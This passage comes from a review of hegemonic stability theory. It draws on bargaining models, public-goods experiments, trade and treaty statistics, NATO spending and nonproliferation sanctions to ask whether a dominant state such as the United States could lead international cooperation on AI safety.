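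Smaller states can block a proposal in an organisation that includes everyone, but large states can take the matter elsewhere. In 2001, developing countries and campaigners won more room for public health in the world trade rules on drug patents. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent protection. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU wanted tougher financial standards that would have been costly for banks in developing countries. They worked mainly through a small club, the Financial Stability Forum.

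The outcome is different when two governments with large markets disagree. Suppose the partner in the example also gains 2.5 without a match. Each government will then keep its own method, because adopting the other's would bring it only 2. A common method would still be worth more in total, 6 rather than 5. If the leader paid the partner 1 to switch, each would end with 3. But if switching costs the partner's testers and companies more than 1, no payment can make both sides better off.

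Drezner found this pattern in the regulation of genetically modified crops. Farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups could not easily leave the market, so they fought changes to the rules they were used to. The United States dominated production of these crops, but it could not change the rules in Europe, another large market. The rest of the world split between the two systems.

In a review of *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Bach cautions that the theory rests on few cases, from a period of only twenty or thirty years. Bach also reports that Drezner expects agreement to become less likely as more economies grow large enough to matter. China now has a large market and its own AI developers, so the dispute over genetically modified crops may be a better guide to AI than the cases in which Washington and Brussels acted together.

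### Chokepoints

A leader can also lower a partner's outside option by cutting it off from something it needs. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why only a few states can do this on a large scale. In networks such as international payments, new users prefer a service that many others already use, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. Many of these hubs are in the United States or other rich countries. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it or deny others access to it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

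A chokepoint differs from a large market. A company shut out of the American market loses its American customers, but a bank shut out of SWIFT, the main messaging service for international payments, has trouble dealing with banks almost anywhere. Switching to a better service would solve the bank's problem only if many other banks switched at the same time.

Control of a hub also depends on law and allies. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could require internet companies to hand over information without its allies' consent, but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off whole countries. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. The American position in AI chips is closer to the financial case, since export controls on chips also need other governments' help. Access to the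 strongest AI models may be another chokepoint, and a June 2026 American order dealt with foreign access to them.

The panopticon effect could help with incident response. Cloud companies may notice an unusually large training run or a customer using a model for attacks before any government does. States have trouble watching one another's AI development, and this would help, at least with developers that rent American computers. But Washington would see most of the information first and could decide whom to tell.

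Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, include chokepoints in a model that measures power as the gap between what a target gets by complying and what it gets after losing access. In the testing example, this gap is 2 at first and 3 once the leader has acted alone. A hegemon that uses all of its power takes the whole gap, leaving the target no better off than if it had lost access. Clayton and colleagues estimate that financial services are an important source of this power for the United States, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing.

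### Substitutes and self-restraint

Countries that expect a hegemon to coerce them have reason to prepare. In the simplest version of the model by Clayton and colleagues, each country supports a domestic substitute and stops using the hegemon's system altogether, because the hegemon would have taken all the gains from using it. Every country ends up worse off than it would have been without coercion. A complete break is an extreme result, and the more general version predicts only that countries tend to move away from what the hegemon controls.

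Even a modest substitute can greatly weaken a chokepoint. If a hegemon's share of an input falls from 95% to 85%, the supply outside its control triples, which may be enough for a medium-sized economy to refuse the hegemon's terms. American leverage from AI chips is near its peak because China makes so few of its own, but that leverage could fall quickly even while American companies still supply most of the world. Access to ordinary AI models is already a weak chokepoint because countries can use Chinese open-weight models instead.

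A dominant state can discourage others from seeking alternatives to its order by limiting what it demands. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that states that emerge powerful from a major war can make their advantage last by binding themselves to institutions. Weaker states accept the order because it protects them from arbitrary treatment, and the leader gives up some immediate gains in return for a system it can maintain with less force.

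The testing example shows when a leader gains by limiting its own demands. Suppose the partner can invest beforehand in a substitute that raises its payoff to 0.5 when the two methods differ. If it expects the leader to take everything it gains from a common method, it builds the substitute and keeps its own method, and the leader gets only 2.5. If the leader can commit to demanding no more than 1, the partner joins and keeps 1, the leader gets 5, and both are better off. Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where a hegemon values rules that constrain it even if they constrain nobody else.

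The promise has to be credible, however. Under American "fast-track" rules, Congress agrees in advance to vote on a trade deal without amending it, so partners need not fear new demands after their companies have invested in selling to the United States. A president's assurance about future chip exports is weaker, because the next president can withdraw it.

A leader may also fail to see the benefit of restraining itself. Moe discusses a well-known account of seventeenth-century England, in which kings could not borrow cheaply because nobody could make them repay. Giving power to Parliament and independent courts solved the problem, which benefited both the Crown and its lenders. But Moe points out that the kings resisted these limits fiercely and accepted them only after violence and revolution. There is therefore little reason to expect Washington to restrain itself just because doing so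 would serve its interests.

### Forecasts for allies and rivals

These arguments lead to different expectations about who will join an agreement led by the United States, and why.

| Argument | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the choice of rule (Krasner) | Adopt the leader's rule and gain less from it than the leader | Adopt it only if they do badly without a common rule |
| Going it alone (Gruber) | Join once staying out has become costly, sometimes at a loss | Join at a loss, or build their own body if they can |
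| Large markets (Drezner) | The EU bargains as an equal; small allies follow | Keep their own standard if their market is large |
| Chokepoints (Farrell and Newman) | Help to run the chokepoint and can weaken it by refusing | Lose access and come under surveillance |
| Substitutes (Clayton and colleagues) | Reduce their dependence if they fear coercion | Invest heavily in replacements |
| Self-binding (Ikenberry) | Accept leadership in return for limits on it | More willing to join if the limits protect them too |

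Allied participation is consistent with most of these accounts, so the terms of an agreement are more useful for distinguishing them. If allies obtain changes to an American draft or limits on American discretion, that fits self-binding or the bargaining power that comes from a large market. If they sign a text they had opposed, just after Washington has made exclusion more harmful to them, Gruber's explanation is more likely. A rival's investment in substitutes is also ambiguous evidence, since China would want its own chip industry for commercial and military reasons even if the United States had never restricted exports.

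### Making market access conditional on safety

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose using the size of democratic markets to raise safety standards everywhere. They expect export controls on chips to lose their effect, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs and many capable models are already open-weight. Instead, democracies would form a coalition and admit only AI services that met safety standards outsiders could verify. Cryptographic records would show which version of a model had run and preserve a log that nobody could alter, so governments would not have to rely on diplomatic promises.

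Whether Chinese developers complied would depend on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose they would gain 2 by meeting the coalition's standard and selling everywhere, while refusing would gain them 1.5 from their home market and 1 from sales to non-allied states. They would refuse, because 2.5 is more than 2. But if non-allied states also began to require certification, and the developers lost more than half of those sales, refusing would be worth less than 2 and they would comply. The policy could therefore depend on countries such as India and Malaysia, which gives them leverage. The coalition could win them over by offering them a share in writing the standard or help with the cost of testing. It could also threaten to exclude their companies, in which case they might join even if that left them worse off than before.

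The coalition would also have to manage without the services it excluded. A ban on Chinese open-weight models, for example, would raise costs for the American companies that use them. Each member would be tempted to let in cheap uncertified services while the others kept excluding them. Washington and Brussels would first have to agree on one standard, which would involve the same kind of dispute as the one between the leader and the partner.

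Conditional market access works better for spreading evaluation standards than for controlling dangerous capabilities. A company that wants to sell has to take the test, and the United States would start with an advantage in choosing that test because it plays a large role in evaluation guidance. But border rules cannot stop people from downloading model weights or a government from using its own model, so the weakest-link problem remains.

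Cryptographic records do not fill this gap, because they can prove which model ran but not that it is safe. Someone still has to define the tests and the passing mark. If the coalition admitted every developer that passed, including Chinese ones, it would limit its own power in the way Ikenberry described. If it raised the mark whenever a Chinese model reached it, Chinese developers would have little reason to seek certification and more reason to build their own market.

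## Laboratory experiments and crisis simulations

The models so far assume that states calculate their gains and act on them. Experiments can test whether people do this when their own money is at stake, and most such experiments use the public-goods game. Three players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, keeping the rest. Every token in the pot pays half a token to each of the three, no matter who put it there. If all of them contribute everything, each ends with 30. If two do so and the third contributes nothing, the third ends with 40 and the others with 20. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, and three such players each end with the 20 they started with.

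Real players usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on. Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see what the others gave and can pay to punish them, typically spending one token to make another player lose three. Many people do this, although a selfish player never would, and contributions usually rise as a result.

### A player who gains enough to pay alone

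Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put one player in the position of Olson's leader. They had 81 people in Amsterdam play ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In equal groups, each token in the pot paid every member 0.5. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member received 1.5 per token and so gained by contributing even if the others gave nothing. In some groups of each kind, members could punish one another, and all had equal power to do so.

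| Group | Total contributed (of 60) | Each weak player gives | Strong player gives | Each weak player earns | Strong player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no punishment | 12.6 | 4.2 | – | 22.1 | – |
| Privileged, no punishment | 26.0 | 4.5 | 17.0 | 28.5 | 42.0 |
| Equal, with punishment | 47.2 | 15.7 | – | 23.7 | – |
| Privileged, with punishment | 37.1 | 9.3 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 52.4 |

Without punishment, groups with a strong player contributed twice as much in total as groups of equals. The weak players gave no less than players in equal groups, although both gave so little that they had little room to give less. The weak players also earned more than players in equal groups, as Kindleberger's version of the theory predicts.

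Strong players did not give everything, although doing so would have earned them the most. They gave less after rounds in which the weak players had given little. In theory, a leader's threat to withhold the public good is not credible, but some people evidently carry it out, at least partly. Withholding did not help them here, since the weak players' contributions kept falling.

Once players could punish, equal groups overtook privileged ones in total contributions, but the gap could be due to chance because each treatment had only six to eight groups. The evidence is firmer that weak players gave less alongside a strong player than among equals. Reuben and Riedl trace this to two causes. First, strong players punished about as much as anyone else, but with little regard to how much the target had contributed. Second, weak players who had given nothing responded to punishment only about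 half as strongly as free riders in equal groups. They may have felt that they did not deserve it, because a strong player who gives a lot is also serving its own interests.

Punishment also changed who benefited. Weak players in privileged groups earned 28.5 tokens a round without it and 24.2 with it, about what they would have earned among equals. The strong player's earnings rose by about ten tokens, though the statistical evidence is weaker. Olson's exploitation of the great by the small therefore disappeared once players could punish one another. Smaller states may be better off with a leader that has a strong interest in the public good only as long as nobody tries to enforce contributions.

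### Unequal power to punish

A hegemon can also differ from other states in how much damage its sanctions do. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports an experiment in which some players' punishments hurt more than others'. Cooperation depended on the group's overall punishing power. After controlling for the average strength of punishment, groups with unequal power cooperated about as well as groups with equal power.

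The strong players punished more and earned more. It is uncertain whether they also contributed less. Nikiforakis and colleagues report in the published version that strong players contributed similar amounts to the others, but in an earlier working paper they reported that strong players contributed less.

If several players can punish a defector, they still have to settle who will do it. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups left the job to their strongest member without discussing it, and that member punished even at a net loss. The strongest member's role is close to that of Kindleberger's stabiliser.

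A single enforcer may also make fewer mistakes. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment But Does Not Increase Cooperation*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) compared central punishment with punishment by all players, varying how reliable the players' information about one another's contributions was. When the information was moderately unreliable, punishment by all players escalated and wasted a lot of money, though it kept cooperation going for longer. It also often fell on people who had cooperated, which central punishment did not. Governments can likewise see little of one another's AI development, so a leader that alone decided on sanctions might spare some innocent developers, but the experiment gives no reason to expect more cooperation overall.

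Punishing a rival who can strike back is different from punishing one weak free rider as part of a large group. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) note in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that in many two-player games, players who pay to punish end up with less than those who don't. The United States and China are closer to the two-player case.

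### Leaders who go first and can shut others out

In other experiments, the leader gains no more from the public good than anyone else but contributes first, and the other players see the amount before they decide. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled data from 14 such studies, all with randomly chosen leaders. Players contributed an average of 38% of their endowments in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers.

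The leader's effect shrank as groups grew. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that each extra member reduces it by about six percentage points, which would leave no effect at around six members. The evidence for that figure is thin because the studies used groups of only three to six. If the pattern holds, an American example on AI safety should have more influence among the few countries that can build frontier models than under a general treaty with dozens of members.

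Leaders achieved much more when they could exclude people. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) let some leaders shut one member out of the benefits for the next round, which turned the public good into a club good. Each group had four players with 25 units each, and each unit contributed to the pot paid every player 0.4 units. If the group contributed everything, each member would earn 40 units, while an excluded player would have only the original 25.

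In *The dos and don’ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, Rivas and Sutter (2008) compare those results with results from their own new treatments. The averages below cover the first 16 rounds.

| Treatment | Groups | Average contribution (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 14 | 10.0 |
| Leader can exclude one member | 14 | 20.8 |
| Leader can reward one member | 19 | 14.2 |
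| A member volunteers to go first | 17 | 15.7 |
| The experimenters decide who goes first | 14 | 8.7 |
| Leader contributes last | 18 | 10.9 |

Contributions also stayed high when leaders could exclude members, but when leaders could give rewards, contributions declined as leaders gave fewer of them. This is the best laboratory evidence that a leader who controls access can sustain cooperation. Leaders mostly excluded members who had given much less than the leaders themselves, as a defender of the theory would hope. But the rules left them little room to use the power in other ways. They could not demand a private payment for letting someone stay, or support for an unrelated policy, as a dominant state might. Each exclusion also hurt the leader, because the group lost a contributor, whereas a government that withholds an AI model from a foreign country may lose only some sales.

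### How the leader got the job

Rivas and Sutter compared groups with volunteer leaders to groups with imposed leaders. They imposed leaders in the same order in which members of the first groups had volunteered, so the groups differed only in whether their leaders had chosen to lead. Contributions were almost 80% higher with volunteers. Groups with imposed leaders contributed no more than groups with no leader.

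That last result seems to conflict with the pooled studies, in which leaders picked at random did raise contributions. The reason may be that the role kept passing from one member to another in the imposed groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found lower contributions where the leader changed between rounds, although Güth and colleagues saw no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders.

*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman 2011) directly tested whether a leader's mandate matters, in an experiment with farmers in Uganda. A single monitor had the power to punish. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lot. People responded more to the authority of an elected monitor, although both kinds could impose penalties. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri 2012), from the same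 project, combined the games with data on how the farmers behaved in their own organisations. It covered 1,541 farmers in 50 communities, a far larger and more varied sample than the usual few dozen students, and again found that central authority helped cooperation.

The farmers belonged to cooperatives that an American-funded development project had helped organise. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, points out that such groups had already overcome the difficulty of forming. The Ugandan results therefore apply better to running a regime than to founding one.

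In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) came closer to the founding problem by letting players give others their power to punish. Groups in which everyone punished separately failed to stop free riding. Groups that could transfer the power sustained cooperation, because members who cooperated but disliked punishing gave their power to those willing to use it. A dominant enforcer emerged by consent, even though nobody started with an advantage.

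But the groups that would benefit most from a leader may be the least likely to consent to one. In the last eight rounds of the games that Rivas and Sutter analysed, a group kept its leader only if all four members agreed. Where leaders could exclude members, eight of 14 groups agreed at the first vote and nine at the second. The groups that refused both times had contributed the least before the votes, and they contributed the least afterwards. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, found a similar pattern after sorting people by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game. Strict rules with high penalties worked even in uncooperative groups when the experimenters imposed them, but not when the groups had to develop the rules by voting.

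Governments have no neutral authority above them that can impose rules as an experimenter does. The nearest substitute is a dominant state, which would also be one of the players and would write the rules with its own interests in mind. These experiments therefore support coercion by a neutral authority more than coercion by a hegemon. They also suggest that Washington would gain more from a coalition whose members asked it to lead than from one whose members it pressed to join.

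### Unequal wealth and a shared disaster

In the games described so far, each extra token brings a little more benefit. Some dangers instead have a threshold, and efforts that fall short of it are wasted. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave groups of six a target of €120 to contribute over ten rounds. If a group missed the target, its members faced a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it made three players pay €4 a round and the other three nothing, so the rich began free play with €40 and the poor with €28.

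Half of the equal groups reached the target, but only a fifth of the unequal ones did. When players could make non-binding pledges, 60% of the unequal groups succeeded. In successful groups, the rich signalled early that they would contribute more, and the gap in wealth tended to close. The three rich players were not equivalent to a hegemon, since each could wait for the other two to contribute. But the result weakens the idea that concentrated resources help by themselves, and it favours Keohane's view that easy communication can overcome many obstacles to cooperation.

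Wealth also influences which project a group chooses. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues offered groups several public goods, each needing a minimum sum, so members had to agree on one. Groups tended to fund the option their wealthiest member preferred, although that member could not force them to. The members seem to have expected one another to choose it. The wealthy then paid much more of the cost, which offset most of the difference in players' starting wealth.

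This experiment is a laboratory version of the dispute over testing methods between the leader and its partner, and the leader gets its way without using power. If American evaluation methods become the common standard, that alone would not show coercion. How the costs are divided would be more informative, since in the experiment the player whose choice won also paid the most.

### From students to governments

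Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Participants in Amsterdam earned about €14 for an hour, and ten of the 14 studies that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled took place in Germany. A government answers to voters, companies and its armed forces, and it could lose far more from a mistake about AI than these participants could lose in a game. Higher stakes could make governments more careful about cooperation or more afraid of being exploited, and we cannot tell from these experiments which is more likely.

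The structure of the games is a bigger problem than the participants. Players usually cannot leave, join another group or build a substitute, so a strong player does not have to hold back to keep the others from leaving. In practice, states can use Chinese open-weight models instead, so the results on exclusion are likely to overstate what a dominant state could achieve by withholding ordinary AI models, though less so for the newest models or advanced chips.

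The players are also strangers, without alliances or a shared history, so the games cannot show whether allies and non-allied states would react differently to the same leader. The games also add the players' contributions together, which suits funding a shared test or warning system but not controlling dangerous capabilities, a weakest-link problem in which the smallest contribution determines the outcome.

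### Simulated AI crises

Crisis simulations remove some of these restrictions. Players act as governments and companies, negotiate in their own words, and can keep secrets, break promises or start rival programmes. One long-running exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

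International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Races between the teams were destabilising, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity was critical, since a lead is worth less if rivals can steal the technology. The games resemble Keohane's account of cooperation in that players could see their common interest and reach a deal, but then had trouble trusting it.

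The evidence from the games is weaker than the laboratory evidence. It consists of patterns that facilitators noticed, and the designers built their own assumptions about how AI develops into the game. The games also weren't a controlled test of dominance. For that, the organisers would have to run the same emergency many times with similar players, give one country a large lead in some games and a small one in others, and record who warned whom, how quickly, and what they asked for in return.

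## Statistical studies of trade, alliances and nuclear weapons

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot vary a hegemon's power, so they compare historical periods and countries. Most of these studies examine trade, which has the longest records, but others examine military spending in alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear studies offer the closest comparison to AI because they concern a dangerous capability that governments tried to keep others from getting.

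### Two centuries of trade

Krasner (1976) ran an early and influential test in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*. He counted trade as becoming more open when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income, and less of it stayed within regional blocs. He then checked whether trade became more open while one economy was pulling ahead of the others in income, size, trade and foreign investment. The table shows his conclusions next to one of these measures, the largest trading country's trade divided by that of the second-largest.

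| Period | World trade | Largest trader relative to the next | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opens | Britain, 2.0 (1860) to 2.2 (1880) | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closes a little | Britain, 2.2 (1880) to 2.2 (1890) | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opens | Britain, down to 1.2 (1913) | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closes | United States, 1.3 (1928) to 1.1 (1937) | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opens | United States, 1.4 (1950) to 2.2 (1958) | Yes |
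| 1960 to the mid-1970s | Opens | United States, down to 1.2 (1973) | No |

The theory fits three periods out of six, and the fit is doubtful in one of those three. Between 1880 and 1900, Britain's lead over the United States in income per head shrank from 30% to 5%, but its lead in trade hardly changed and its lead in foreign investment grew slightly.

Krasner attributed the cases that did not fit his theory to delay. Governments change course only after a shock such as a depression or a war, and the new policy then strengthens the industries and banks that profit from it. London's financiers kept Britain open to trade after its lead had faded. In the United States, a century of protection had given import-competing industries strong influence over Congress, which raised tariffs again in 1930 although the country was already the strongest economy. This explanation is plausible, but the theory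 includes no rule for how long a delay should last, so few dates could count against it. Britain gave up free trade about fifty years after its peak, while the United States took about half as long to open up after it became the leading economy.

It is also unclear how much the hegemon did to open other countries' markets. In a 1983 article, Timothy McKeown examined European tariffs and found little sign that Britain had pushed other governments to lower them. Krasner thought Britain played a larger role, but he accepted that it could neither entice nor compel the United States, whose economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, to open its market.

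Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, used a regression instead of judging whole periods, to estimate how closely each of several factors was associated with the level of world trade. The data came at roughly five-year intervals and ended in 1965. Mansfield tried two sets of dates for hegemony. Gilpin counted Britain as hegemon until 1914, and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein only until 1873. Mansfield also tried delays of one, three and five years between power and trade. The results depended partly on whose dates were used, since only Gilpin's dates with a three-year delay gave statistically significant results for every factor.

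Mansfield also measured how unequally the major powers shared population, industry and military strength. The relationship with trade was U-shaped, with the most trade when power was either spread out or heavily concentrated. One explanation is that a large importer can push down foreign prices by taxing imports. Small countries cannot do this, and a very dominant one may decide that it gains more from an open system. Trade would then be lowest when a few powers are large enough to affect prices but none is dominant. This implies that trade could suffer if American dominance fades into rivalry with China, but also that trade can be open without a hegemon.

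All these tests have too few cases. There have been only two hegemons in two centuries, with a gap between them. If hegemony made no difference and trade had an even chance of being open in each of the three eras, the pattern the theory predicts (open, closed, open) would still occur one time in eight. Researchers usually require a probability of one in twenty or less. More frequent measurements add little, because 1955 and 1960 are not independent tests of American leadership. Mansfield's model had nine explanatory factors but only four observations after 1945. The eras also differed in many other ways. For example, American leadership after 1945 coincided with a common enemy, which gave Western Europe and Japan a separate reason to cooperate.

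### Measuring dominance

Scholars also disagree about what to count when measuring hegemony. In *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, Russett (1985) distinguished a state's power base from its control over outcomes. America's share of world output had fallen, but he found that its control over outcomes had not declined much, especially when security was counted alongside economics. Strange took a similar view, and Cohen concludes that the sceptics about American decline were largely right.

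If the United States was still a hegemon after 1960, that explains why trade kept opening, and the last period that did not fit Krasner's theory now fits. But measuring hegemony by outcomes risks making the theory true by definition, since any state that gets the cooperation it wants would count as dominant. A fair test must measure power before anyone knows how the cooperation turned out. Russett added that many of the goods the United States provided were private ones that benefited it in particular. Providing those goods is weak evidence that it was the generous leader Kindleberger described.

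Measures of resources also give different rankings. The older Composite Index of National Capability, which uses total and urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use and steel production, has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s. The newer Global Power Index adds research, technology, diplomacy and trade, and puts the United States well ahead, although its score had fallen to less than twice China's by 2022. The choice of measure is just as important for AI, where the American lead is much wider in computing power than in models.

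The largest recent test, *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), uses the newer index. It collects almost 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 and calculates each country's share of new treaties in each decade. Being a hegemon was associated with a share five to eight percentage points higher, after controlling for population, exports and lasting differences between countries. This is a large difference, since even the biggest powers sign only 10–25% of the world's treaties in a decade. An earlier paper by the same team, *Hegemony and International Alignment* (2025), used United Nations votes instead of treaties, but these votes cover a narrow set of issues and start only after 1945.

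The finding concerns only countries' shares of treaties, and a country's share can rise while the world signs fewer treaties. Broner and colleagues also compare countries within the same decade, so their regression cannot show whether decades with a hegemon had more cooperation overall. Lending and finance treaties are the largest category, at more than a fifth of the total, and any rich country that lends widely will sign many of them.

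Treaty totals give the theory mixed support. Treaty-making grew under both British and American leadership, collapsed in the two world wars, and fell by a similar proportion after 2001. Broner and colleagues attribute the decline after 2001 to the rise of rival powers, and American dominance did shrink in those years. But multilateral treaty-making had begun to fall before 2001, not long after the American lead peaked.

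The treaty counts also show how quickly non-allied states can turn to another power. In the 1990s, most countries signed more treaties with the United States than with China. By the 2010s, most were signing more with China, especially in the developing world.

### Who pays in an alliance

Military alliances allow a more direct test of Olson's idea that the large members of a group pay for the small ones. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good that protects every member of an alliance. They ranked the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) by the size of their economies and by the share of output they spent on defence in 1964. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share. The United States spent about 9% and Luxembourg less than 2%.

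Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the larger members' heavier burden had faded after the late 1960s, and they linked this to a change of strategy. NATO had relied mainly on American nuclear weapons, which protected all members at once. From 1967 it planned to meet an attack first with ordinary troops, and troops on one border do less for a country on another. Armies also do things that only their own country values, such as putting down unrest or helping after a flood. The more a member keeps the benefits of its own spending, the less reason it has to leave the spending to others. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found that the larger members again carried a heavier burden from 2004.

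In 2014, only three NATO members met the alliance's guideline of spending 2% of output on defence. NATO estimates that all members met it in 2025, and that Poland (4.5%), Lithuania (4.0%), Latvia (3.7%) and Estonia (3.4%) spent a larger share than the United States (3.2%). The United States still accounted for about 60% of the alliance's total spending.

Two causes of the rise in European military spending are hard to separate. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and American presidents had been pressing Europeans to spend more for years. Donald Trump also questioned whether the United States would defend those that did not. Fear of Russia better explains why the countries nearest to it spend the most, though American pressure may explain why distant members such as Spain and Portugal increased their spending at all.

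These figures test only one part of the theory, free riding under a leader. The United States has led NATO since 1949, so nobody can compare how the alliance works with and without a leader. The American budget also pays for forces in Asia and elsewhere, which makes the American contribution to Europe's defence look larger than it is. Sandler's point is more useful for shared work on AI. Governments have a reason to pay for their own testing teams, which they can also use for their own purposes, but less reason to pay for a public library of tests.

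### Nuclear weapons and states that depend on Washington

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following decades, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist. Miller set out to explain the drop. The usual view was that sanctions contributed little to it, because they rarely stopped a programme once it was running.

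Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that studying only the sanctions that were imposed leaves out the countries deterred by the threat of them. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programmes a credible threat. Governments with much to lose then stayed away from the bomb, and only those with little to lose went ahead and were sanctioned. For example, if ten countries considered a programme and six dropped the idea because they depended on American trade or arms, the United States would sanction only the other four. If one of those four gave in, the success rate of imposed sanctions would be one in four, even though the policy had stopped seven of the ten programmes.

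The statistics in Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), match this account. Since the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Miller attributes most of the decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions. The threat could also end a programme already under way if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment, as happened in Taiwan.

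One objection is that many of these states also had American protection, and so less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence against this as a full explanation, since both started weapons programmes while they had defence treaties with Washington. But they did so when those commitments were beginning to seem less reliable, and protection and punishment probably worked together. In the same years, more countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their rules.

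This is the best statistical evidence that one dominant state can keep a dangerous capability from spreading. It supports the coercive version of the theory because the United States threatened to withdraw support, although other states benefited from the added safety without contributing. Such a threat can work only on states that need something from the United States.

### One dominant state or two

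Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, colluded through the NPT to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A superpower that pressed only its own allies would strain its alliances while its rival shared the benefit, so each had reason to act only if the other did too. Even together, the superpowers did not have the resources to coerce every state, so most states had to join willingly, as part of a bargain that also kept their neighbours from getting the bomb. The data Coe and Vaynman collected on how the superpowers reacted when a state refused to join the treaty or broke it supported their predictions.

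Historians have questioned why the superpowers colluded more than whether they did. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet arsenal catching up with the American one, which forced both governments to accept the status quo in Europe. Nuti also thinks larger Cold War aims took priority over nonproliferation when the two clashed. In Pakistan's case, for example, Harold Brown, then President Carter's defence secretary, said Washington still objected to the country's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

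The treaty may also have had an effect of its own, but this is difficult to measure because governments that never wanted nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) controlled for each government's estimated willingness to make treaty commitments in general, and found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result supports Keohane's view that rules and shared information have effects of their own, but members also knew that two superpowers backed the treaty. Kaplow (2014) proposes a mechanism that could work without superpower backing, in which states decide whether to keep their commitments based on how well others have kept theirs.

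The years after 1991 help separate the effect of one superpower from that of two. The Soviet Union was gone, and the United States had a larger lead than at any time since the late 1940s. New nuclear weapons programmes stayed rare, which suggests that one dominant state can maintain a non-proliferation regime. This is weak evidence on whether one state could have founded the regime, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was already more than twenty years old and most countries had joined. North Korea, the only country to build its first nuclear weapon since 1991, had lost its Soviet patron and needed little from Washington.

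American leverage may be weakening. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that the conditions that made American policy effective are declining, so Washington will have to offer more for each deal, and that the order it leads will appeal less to both allies and adversaries. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, warns that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would lead more states to seek nuclear weapons, and sees only a small window for the three to work together.

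The current situation in AI resembles the Cold War more than the years after 1991, because China offers a substitute for most American models. American pressure alone restrains mainly the states that need American chips or the best models. Joint pressure by the United States and China would reach nearly everyone, but it would be harder to apply than nuclear sanctions, because a bomb programme requires years of work and large plants that inspectors can find, while anyone can copy the weights of a published model in hours.

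### Agreements without the United States

If cooperation needed a hegemon, treaties that the United States rejects should fail. Stefan Brem and Kendall Stiles collected counterexamples in *Cooperating Without America* (2009), a book of case studies on regimes that other states built without American support. The book shows that such regimes can exist, but not how often they succeed, because the editors chose only regimes that had come into being. A proper comparison would start from all the treaties that governments tried to negotiate, with and without the United States, and count how many came into force and changed what states did. It would also have to account for the United States' tendency to stay out of treaties that would burden it heavily, since these may be difficult treaties in any case.

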